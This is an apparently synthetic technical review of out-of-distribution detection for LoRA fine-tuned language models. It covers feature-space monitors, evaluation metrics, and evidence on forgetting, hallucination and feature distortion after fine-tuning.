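# Out-of-distribution detection for fine-tuned language models using feature-space monitors

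## Fine-tuned models, unfamiliar queries and what a monitor does

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. A developer might fine-tune a general-purpose language model by training it further on one subject, such as medical exam questions, and then release it to users who can ask about anything. The model will answer a question about tenancy law as fluently as one about blood pressure, so users can't tell from its fluency that the extra training covered only medicine. A feature-space monitor runs alongside the model and compares the model's internal activations for each query with its activations for the fine-tuning data. It flags the query if the two are too far apart.

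### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Its developers pretrain it on a very large general corpus, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, usually domain-specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialised version takes up as much storage as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a size of 350 gigabytes per copy for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

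Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and an input vector x. The pretrained layer computes Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds two small trainable matrices, A with r rows and k columns and B with d rows and r columns, so that the layer computes

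Wx + BAx

where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, which makes the model identical to the pretrained one when training begins. (Hu and colleagues also multiply the added term by a constant, which changes nothing below.) With r set to 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, the file for GPT-3 came to 35 megabytes.

To compute the added term, the layer first multiplies x by A, which reduces it to a vector of r numbers, Ax. It then multiplies Ax by B to get the d numbers that it adds to Wx. Everything the adapter contributes at that layer passes through Ax, so some monitors use those r numbers as features. *Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) adapted a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to medical questions with r set to 16, while the model's internal vectors had 4,096 entries.

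At deployment, an engineer can add BA into W so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The merged layer then does a single multiplication and never computes Ax, so a monitor that needs Ax also needs its own copy of A.

### In and out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) query is of the kind found in the fine-tuning data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) query differs in kind from that data, whether or not the model can answer it. Neither definition depends on the pretraining corpus, as *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) notes in a footnote.

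A query to a fine-tuned model counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) if nothing like it occurs in the fine-tuning data, even if the pretraining corpus covers it. A small classifier trained from scratch has processed only its training set, so an input from outside is unfamiliar in every sense. By contrast, a modern model's pretraining corpus very likely contains thousands of pages on tenancy law, and a version fine-tuned on medical data may well get a tenancy question right, but the question is still OOD. If the pretraining corpus set the standard instead, hardly any ordinary question in English would count as OOD, and a monitor would have almost nothing to flag. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a web-sized corpus stops at a cut-off date, so some queries would be new by either standard. Using the fine-tuning data is also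 more practical, because a team that fine-tunes somebody else's model has its own data but seldom has the pretraining data.

OOD therefore describes a query's relation to one dataset. The same tenancy question is ID if the base model has a legal adapter instead. An OOD label also does not mean that the answer will be wrong.

Formally, an OOD query is of a different "kind" if it comes from a different probability distribution than the fine-tuning queries. But nobody can write down the distribution of medical questions, and a single query has no label showing which distribution it came from. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) wrote that there was little consensus on a formal definition. Researchers mostly use a proxy in which questions from one dataset, or from some of its classes, count as ID, and questions from elsewhere count as OOD.

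### Kinds of shift

Near-OOD queries come from a related subject and far-OOD queries from an unrelated one. For a medical question-answering model, a question about the iron content of lentils is near-OOD and a question about a landlord's right to keep a deposit is far-OOD. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines near-OOD queries slightly differently, as those that share a domain with the training data but belong to a new class. For example, if requests about transfers are ID, requests about balances are near-OOD. The paper adds that near-OOD queries are typically harder to recognise than far-OOD ones.

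The difference between ID and near-OOD data can be quite small. Salimbeni and colleagues used a large set of medical entrance-exam questions as ID and took their near-OOD questions from the clinical knowledge, anatomy and college biology subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. An anatomy question would fit easily in a medical entrance exam, and a clinical knowledge question even more easily. In cases like these, "near-OOD" means little more than "from a different question bank", and a monitor that accepts many such questions may not be making mistakes that would worry a hospital.

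A separate distinction concerns what has changed. Semantic shift is a change in topic or class. Non-semantic shift, also known as background shift, is a change in style, length or source with the classes unchanged. Arora and colleagues make this precise for classifiers by splitting the features of a text into a semantic part, whose distribution depends on the label y, and a background part, whose distribution is the same for every label:

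p = p, while p(semantic | y) ≠ p(semantic).

In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic because it goes with positive reviews, while "movie" is background. Replacing the film reviews with book reviews changes the background but leaves the semantic part roughly the same. A question-answering model has no fixed set of labels, so topic has to stand in for class. For a medical model trained on human patients, a question about the right dose for a horse is a semantic shift. If someone describes ordinary chest pain in a long, misspelt, worried message rather than in the terse style of an exam question, the shift is non-semantic.

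Most operators would want the horse question flagged and the chest-pain message answered. Whether the model can handle the second kind of change has to be tested. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a classifier fine-tuned on short film-review snippets lost under two points of accuracy on full-length reviews, while one fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another lost twelve points on sentences from other genres. Real queries often involve both kinds of change at once.

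### One query through a monitor

Before deployment, the developer runs the fine-tuning queries through the model, stores their feature vectors or a summary of them, and fits a boundary around them. The developer also sets a threshold, usually with a calibration set of in-distribution (ID) queries held out from training. After deployment, a user of the medical model asks how much iron a cup of cooked lentils contains.

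As the model processes the query, the monitor first takes numbers from chosen internal layers and combines them into one feature vector. Salimbeni and colleagues take Ax for every token at each of two matrices in each of 32 layers. They average over the tokens and concatenate the results, so the vector has the same length however long the query is. With r at 16, that length should be 32 × 2 × 16 = 1,024, although the paper gives the product as 2,048. These numbers depend only on the query, so the monitor can act before the model starts to answer.

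Next, the monitor compares the vector with the boundary. It may compute a distance to the centre of the fine-tuning data or to the nearest stored examples, or it may check whether the vector falls inside any of a set of boxes. The outcome is typically an OOD score, with higher values for vectors further out. (Uppaal and colleagues, among others, reverse the sign, so that a low score marks an OOD query.)

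The monitor flags any query that scores above the threshold, which is usually set so that about 95% of ID queries pass. A box monitor needs no separate score because the size of its boxes determines how readily it flags queries.

In the last step, the model answers the lentil question if it passes the monitor. If the monitor flags it, the system follows the operator's policy. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a classifier monitor that replaces the predicted class with a "do not know" warning when it flags an input. A language model can likewise refuse to answer, or the system can escalate the query to a person or reroute it to another model. LoRA makes it easy to reroute the query to the original general-purpose model, since the system only has to leave out the BAx term. That model may be better suited to a question about lentils.

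### Measuring a monitor

Suppose an evaluator sends a monitor 1,000 ID queries and 200 OOD queries, and the monitor flags 50 of the ID queries and 150 of the OOD queries. The false-alarm rate, the share of ID queries flagged, is 5%. The detection rate, the share of OOD queries flagged, is 75%. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. FPR95 is the share of OOD queries wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID queries, and lower is better. This monitor accepts 95% of ID queries and wrongly accepts 50 of the 200 OOD queries, so its FPR95 is 25%.

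AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD query gets a higher OOD score than a random ID query, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. If three ID queries score 1, 2 and 5 and two OOD queries score 3 and 6, the OOD query has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

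Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD queries are in use. If one query in a hundred is OOD, then out of 10,000 queries the monitor above will catch 75 of the 100 OOD ones and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 13% of its flags will be correct.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is also easy to misread when comparing papers, because they differ on which class is positive. Uppaal and colleagues and Lang and colleagues treat ID as positive, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID queries that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD queries. Arora and colleagues report the same quantity as FAR95.

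The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values. Suppose a detector scores 90% of OOD queries above every ID query but cannot distinguish the other 10% from ID queries. Its FPR95 is 9.5% if ID is the positive class. If OOD is the positive class, the detector has to flag half of the indistinguishable OOD queries to reach 95% detection, so it also flags half of all ID queries and its FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is 0.95 in both cases, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change it. From here on, FPR95 treats ID as the positive class, and results that use the opposite convention are given as false-alarm rates at 95% detection.

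*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses "FPR95" even more loosely, for the procedure of adjusting a monitor until it accepts 95% of calibration queries. It then reports the share of queries the monitor rejects. On OOD data, that share is the detection rate, so higher is better.

### From novelty detection to language models

The idea of detecting unfamiliar inputs is older than language models. It has also been called novelty detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition, with small differences in set-up. Henzinger and colleagues trace runtime monitors for neural networks back to a proposal by Bishop, who used the statistical likelihood of an input to measure its novelty. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified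 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that scored an input using only the probability a classifier gave to its top class. Taken at face value, that probability is a poor guide, since a digit classifier assigned random noise to one of its digits with 91% confidence on average. But it still tended to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID ones, so it could be used to rank them. With a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, the score separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. With a grammatical tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was only 0.61 against weblogs, whose style was closer to the training text. They also proposed a method that judged an input by how well an added network component could reconstruct it.

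In 2019, Henzinger and colleagues moved the check from the output of image classifiers to their hidden layers, arguing that training does not teach a classifier to lower its confidence on novel inputs. For text, the larger change was pretraining. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained film-review classifiers and tested them on text from five other datasets, again using confidence as the score. When the threshold was set to detect 95% of OOD text from internet newsgroups, older architectures also flagged close to 100% of the film reviews. Pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa always beat chance but were far from separating film reviews cleanly from OOD text.

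Arora and colleagues then showed that the ranking of methods depends on the kind of shift. They compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model fine-tuned on the ID data. When the shift was semantic (news categories absent from training), confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 and perplexity 0.60. When the shift was non-semantic (between short and full-length film reviews), confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 and perplexity 0.98. The models in that main comparison had little more than 100 million parameters each, and much of the evidence from before 2024 comes from classifiers of about that size.

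Research on larger generative models is newer and still limited. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model to generate text, rather than classify it, harmed OOD detection less as training went on. In the LoRA studies that followed, Salimbeni and colleagues (2024) used a model with seven billion parameters and Wu and colleagues (2025) used one with half a billion, both small by 2026 standards. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), lists LoRA-based detection alongside a score that compares a text's probability under the fine-tuned model and under its pretrained original. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies unfamiliar safety failures rather than unfamiliar topics, and includes detectors built on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

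## Why a fine-tuned model can answer badly outside its domain

MetaMath-7B is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematical word problems. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked it whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. The model replied that 30 of the 50 states have nuclear plants, divided 30 by 50 to get 60%, took 60% of 50 to get 30 again, and concluded that the US has 30 nuclear power plants, ending with "The answer is: 30".

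The model's first sentence already implies a yes. The rest is unnecessary arithmetic, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because a state can have more than one plant. The same model correctly calculated an income of $18 a day in a school problem about selling duck eggs, which is much closer to its training data.

One example can't show how common such answers are, or whether the original Llama 2 would have done better. Zhang and colleagues present it as typical of fine-tuned models, and *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), which studies medical models, also describes specialised models as prone to incorrect or unreliable output on OOD inputs. But to find out what fine-tuning contributes, researchers have to test a model before and after fine-tuning, or change one thing in the training data and hold the rest fixed. Such experiments point to several separate causes.

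### The trained answer format takes over

The form of MetaMath's answer comes from its training data, which contains 395,000 maths problems with worked solutions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) includes two of them, and both solutions end with "The answer is:" and a number.

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly a model fine-tuned on one task starts using that task's answer format on others. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and reply "True" or "False". During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, each with one solved example of the expected answer format. After 300 training steps, it replied "True" or "False" to 90% of the trivia questions. After 500 steps,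 it gave one of those replies to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. When asked to summarize a report on Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model replied only "True".

They also looked at when the model learns the format. They made a copy of the training data with the labels shuffled, so the model could learn only to output "True" or "False", not which was correct. Then they compared the gradients, the directions in which each dataset would push the model's weights. The two gradients were almost parallel at the first step, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity had dropped to around 0.2 by step 400. The model learned to say "True" or "False" before it learned which was correct, so stopping early would not have prevented the problem.

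However, the underlying abilities had largely survived. Wang and colleagues trained another copy in two stages. They first froze the model and trained a "soft prompt", a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which captured most of the format. They then trained the model itself with the soft prompt attached, and removed the prompt for tasks that needed a different kind of answer. This copy wrote better summaries than the original pretrained model.

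Newer models may be less vulnerable. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on 42,000 samples to classify text for cyber harm, replying with a single token. After training, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, went from 0.854 to 0.856, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, went from 0.595 to 0.596. A possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B could already follow instructions well, whereas mT5 had only been pretrained. This is supported by *Amuro and Char* (2024), which found that matching the test format to the fine-tuning format mattered a great deal for models fine-tuned from early pretraining checkpoints, before they had developed much ability to follow instructions.

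### Earlier skills fade

In this literature, forgetting means a drop in performance on tasks the model could do before fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on either programming or maths problems, using full fine-tuning or LoRA at three ranks, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). They averaged its accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. All three are multiple-choice tests scored from the probabilities the model gives to the options, so a model can't fail them just by writing its answer in the wrong style. Random guessing would average about 0.33.

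| Training method | Code, 1 epoch | Code, 4 epochs | Code, 16 epochs | Maths, 1 epoch | Maths, 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.628 | 0.596 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.568 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.655 | 0.631 | 0.517 | 0.613 | 0.567 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.595 | 0.512 | 0.414 | 0.598 | 0.559 |

Sixteen epochs of full fine-tuning on code lowered the model's score on general tests most of the way to chance. Rank-16 LoRA lost little over the same period, and almost nothing in the first four epochs. It also learned less, solving 36% of a set of programming problems after four epochs, compared with 47% for full fine-tuning. The fairest comparison is between models that learned the same amount. Rank-256 LoRA solved 50% of the programming problems after four epochs, when its score on the general tests was 0.631. Full fine-tuning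 reached 50% after eight epochs, when its general score was 0.446. On maths the two methods were much closer, and full fine-tuning arguably offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

LoRA does not always prevent forgetting, though. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but finds that it can forget more at large learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in performance under ordinary LoRA. Adding a penalty on changes to the weights recovered roughly four percentage points of that drop.

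*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. The paper explains that such losses can also hurt a specialised model within its own subject. Some of its test queries pose a maths problem and add a condition, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that has become better at maths but worse at following instructions can solve the problem and still fail the query. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) compared methods in six combinations of model and task. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest scores in the target domain but severe losses elsewhere, while a method that limited how far the model's outputs could drift at each stage kept general performance close to the original.

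### Training on unknown facts

A fine-tuning dataset often contains facts the pretrained model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that training a model to produce such facts teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions generated from a database. They asked the model each question many times, with varied examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

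A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of "highly known" test questions correctly when training stopped at the best point (after 5 to 10 epochs). The original model had answered these questions correctly under every prompt. After 50 epochs, when the fine-tuned model had memorised its training set, it answered only 55.8% of them correctly. A model trained only on highly known facts stayed above 98% throughout, so the length of training alone does not explain the drop.

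Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear fit over all their training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy here is the percentage of all test questions answered correctly. K is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. The test questions covered the same 12 types of fact as the training data, such as where a place is located. For seven types of fact absent from training, the coefficients of K and U shrank to 3.2 and −3.0. The damage therefore reached questions outside the fine-tuning distribution, but was less than half as large there.

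Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result on newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the main experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on known facts that were absent from the training data rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. With LoRA, final accuracy was still only 78% to 84% across the ranks they tried. Updating only the attention layers (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) kept accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

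To find the mechanism, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places. Some had plausible names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. A million invented places with plausible names lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points. A million random codes lowered it by four at most. When they mixed code fragments into the plausible names, the damage fell in step with the names' similarity to real cities inside the model. Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a matrix that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer y for an old subject by

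η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, u_y and u_new are the vectors for y and for the new fact's answer, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and k_new and k_old are the vectors for the two subjects. The last factor measures how much the subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan because the vectors for the two cities are similar, while a random code leaves Milan almost untouched.

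This explains why a model loses facts it once had, but not what it will say about a subject it never knew. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis that training on unfamiliar examples teaches a model a "blind guess", the mix of answers that gives the lowest average error when the model can't tell the questions apart. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

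Kang and colleagues also used this to make a model more honest. When they labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that reply did not depend on how familiar the question was. A similar choice arises in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards instead of example answers. When a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer or a refusal lost 3, the model learned to guess, because random guessing among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than the −3 for refusing. When refusing lost no points, the model learned to refuse.

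These results may not fully carry over to OOD queries, because Kang and colleagues tested their models on questions from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so even the unfamiliar ones were ID. They distinguish two problems: false but plausible answers to questions outside the pretraining data, and nonsensical answers to questions outside the fine-tuning data. A tenancy question put to a medical model is an example of the second. Pretraining probably covered the law, but the model may not have learned from its medical fine-tuning what a useful legal answer looks like. An obscure question about a local housing by-law could cause both problems.

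Some evidence suggests that newly learned answers also spread to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The harm also extends beyond one-word trivia answers to long-form text, where controlled studies listed in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found more hallucination after training on unknown facts.

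### Confidence stops tracking accuracy

Wrong answers would do less harm if the model gave them low probability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. (This sense of calibration is separate from the calibration set used to choose a monitor's threshold.) Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so its expected calibration error is 10 percentage points.

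Ordinary fine-tuning does little to discourage overconfident answers. According to *PRISM* (2026), it treats each target answer as simply correct, which can push a model to confidently reproduce material it doesn't reliably know. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) compared a fine-tuned BERT classifier with an older convolutional network. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher calibration error (9.5% against 4.0%). The two networks also differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra calibration error came from fine-tuning.

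Results for larger models are less alarming. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that single LoRA models were often overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that combining several improved calibration and accuracy. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) tested seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on classifying hate speech. LoRA and full fine-tuning were both reasonably well calibrated, although LoRA's predictions tended to cluster near 0 and 1. *HypeLoRA* (2026), which tested a small classifier, also found LoRA about as well calibrated as full fine-tuning. Freezing one of the two LoRA matrices reduced calibration error further but lowered accuracy somewhat.

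There is less evidence for this than for forgetting or for the effect of unknown facts. Most of it comes from classification or multiple-choice tasks, and good calibration on ID queries is only weak evidence of good calibration on OOD ones. The 2020 paper argues that temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a trained model's confidence, can't fix calibration on OOD data. Poorly calibrated confidence can still work as a detection score, because Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline only needs confidence to be lower on OOD queries than on ID ones.

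### When the damage is large and when it is small

Narrow data and long training do the most harm. Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2 on Tülu-v2-mix, a set of 326,000 conversation, science, maths and code examples, and the model scored 0.660 on their general tests after two epochs. It scored 0.579 after two epochs on code alone, with about a third as many examples. By the sixth epoch on the mixture, the fully fine-tuned model's score had fallen to 0.621, while rank-16 LoRA scored 0.657. A developer can prevent some of this harm by adding general examples to a specialised dataset, although *Finetune Once* (2025) notes that finding the right proportion takes repeated and expensive training runs for each domain.

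The source of the training answers also matters. According to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), training on text written by another model can damage a model's abilities, while mixing in the model's own harmless outputs preserves them. The length of the answers may also matter. The Qwen3-8B classifier, which showed no measurable loss, had to produce only one token per example, so it had no writing style to learn.

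To preserve factual accuracy, the evidence favours stopping training early or leaving out facts the model doesn't know. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, examples containing unknown facts had almost no effect on accuracy when training stopped at the best point, because the model had not yet learned most of them. Removing these examples prevented most of the decline that came with longer training. Neither option suits a developer who is fine-tuning to add new knowledge, so Kaplan and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new ones. Accuracy fell less in their test of standard fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, ending 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it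 had started.

A subject's distance from the fine-tuning data poorly predicts how much the model's performance on it will drop. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMO, a small set of worked maths problems, and measured the change in each subject of MMLU-Pro. Engineering is closer to maths than history is, yet the engineering score fell by 12% and the history score by only 0.3%. Physics fell by 5.7%, law by 3.7%, maths itself by 0.9% and business by 0.1%. A second model also lost the most in engineering. The invented place names suggest that training may disturb whatever overlaps with it inside the model, which could explain this pattern.

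## What fine-tuning does to the features, and which ones to read

A feature-space monitor can flag a query only if the query's feature vector differs from those of the fine-tuning data. If questions about tenancy law and blood pressure produce nearly the same vector, no boundary will separate them. The developer must therefore choose the features before drawing a boundary. The vector can come from the fine-tuned model or the original pretrained model, and from one layer or many. The developer must also decide how to combine the vectors that the model computes for the query's individual tokens.

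In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues and a second group compared fine-tuned features with pretrained ones in RoBERTa, an encoder (a model that reads text but doesn't generate it) with about 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect but new sources and styles much harder to detect. Uppaal and colleagues described using fine-tuned features as the standard procedure at the time. It seems the obvious choice because fine-tuning adapts a model to the ID data it has to recognise.

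### The same detector before and after fine-tuning

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, built eight pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The shift was mainly non-semantic in four pairs and mainly semantic in the other four. For each pair, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the ID texts, then ran the same detector on features from before and after fine-tuning. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the ID data. The features came from the last layer's vector for a marker that opens every text. In models of this type, that vector is a common summary of the whole text.

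The table gives the FPR95 for each pair, in percent. (The paper calls it FAR95, a name that Arora and colleagues use for a different quantity.)

| ID data | OOD data | Shift | Pretrained features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | Non-semantic | 0.01 | 91.28 |
| Full-length film reviews | Short film reviews | Non-semantic | 1.54 | 47.78 |
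| Tweets, toxic or not | Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | Non-semantic | 44.40 | 88.49 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | Non-semantic | 73.65 | 96.25 |
| News Category, 5 topics | Its other topics | Semantic | 90.14 | 58.16 |
| AGNews, 4 topics | Its other topics | Semantic | 87.64 | 64.06 |
| ROSTD, requests to an assistant | Unknown requests | Semantic | 31.33 | 1.06 |
| CLINC, requests to an assistant | Unknown requests | Semantic | 73.30 | 12.26 |

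On average, fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 29.90% to 80.95% under non-semantic shift and lowered it from 70.68% to 33.89% under semantic shift. Random guessing would give 95%. A detector using the pretrained features separated short reviews from full-length ones almost without error, but after the model was fine-tuned on the short reviews, the same detector did little better than chance.

Fine-tuning had almost the same effect when Chen and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the nearest stored examples, so the detector isn't the cause. Average FPR95 rose from 28.67% to 80.99% for non-semantic shift and fell from 63.92% to 32.84% for semantic shift. They also found the pattern in BERT and in a version of RoBERTa three times as large. Fine-tuned features still detected both kinds of shift better than the classifier's own confidence, which had an FPR95 of 88.94%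 for non-semantic shift and 56.89% for semantic shift.

How much the loss matters depends on what the operator wants flagged. Arora and colleagues' classifier for short film reviews performed well on full-length ones, so a monitor that accepts the longer reviews does little harm. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that accuracy tends to drop significantly under non-semantic shift and that a system should reject such texts where mistakes would have serious consequences. Arora and colleagues' sentence-pair classifier supports this view, since it did much worse on new genres. A feature vector that records a change of style doesn't show whether the model can handle it, so the operator can't decide what to flag from features alone.

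### Why fine-tuned features miss a change of style

The full-length reviews averaged 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so a detector could separate them by length alone. But length is a weak indicator of whether a reviewer liked the film, and training a sentiment classifier does not reward keeping that information. Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning erases general properties like length, which they call task-agnostic features.

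They tested the idea with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from a model's feature vector. If a probe succeeds, the vector contains information about that property. They saved copies of the short-review model during fine-tuning and trained two probes on each copy, one to predict a sentence's length and one to predict whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As the model got better at classifying sentiment, both probes became less accurate, and the AUROC for detecting full-length reviews also fell.

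This is only a correlation, and many other things that change steadily during training would also track the decline. The paper therefore also tried three ways of keeping the model closer to its pretrained state, which should have helped if erased features were the cause.

The first method, an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting, lowered the average FPR95 under non-semantic shift from 80.95% to 78.39%. Giving the classification layer a learning rate ten times higher than the rest of the model lowered it to 76.18%. The third method trained the classification layer alone before training the whole model, so that full training would change the features less. This lowered FPR95 under non-semantic shift to 60.26% but raised it under semantic shift from 33.89% to 41.59%. All three methods reduced FPR95 under non-semantic shift, as the explanation predicts, but none came close to the 29.90% achieved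 with pretrained features that had not been fine-tuned.

### One cluster becomes many

Uppaal and colleagues explain the same trade-off geometrically. Their main ID dataset was 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts to internet discussion groups on 20 topics. They compared a pretrained RoBERTa with copies fine-tuned in several ways, and tested each against seven OOD datasets from other sources. With the Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained features had an FPR95 of 0% on six of these datasets and 1.2% on the seventh, IMDB. The best fine-tuned copy had an FPR95 of 24.8% on RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia on which the pretrained features had 0%.

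Pretrained features did worst when ID and OOD texts came from the same source. When some topics from *HuffPost* headlines served as ID and the rest as OOD, their FPR95 was 93.9%, barely better than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 46.7%.

To see why, the paper measured angles between feature vectors. In the pretrained model, the centres of the 20 newsgroup topics were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic. The topics overlapped so heavily that they effectively formed one cluster for the whole dataset. A pair of sentences from Wikipedia fell outside that cluster, so the detector caught it easily, but a headline on an unseen topic fell inside the cluster for headlines, so the detector could not distinguish it from headlines on familiar topics.

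A single epoch of fine-tuning split the one cluster into a cluster per topic. The newsgroup centres were then about 90 degrees apart, and posts lay roughly 20 degrees from their own centre. Fine-tuning teaches the model to sort every text into one of its classes, and the model does this to OOD texts too, with only partial success. According to Uppaal and colleagues, these texts end up between the class clusters they most resemble.

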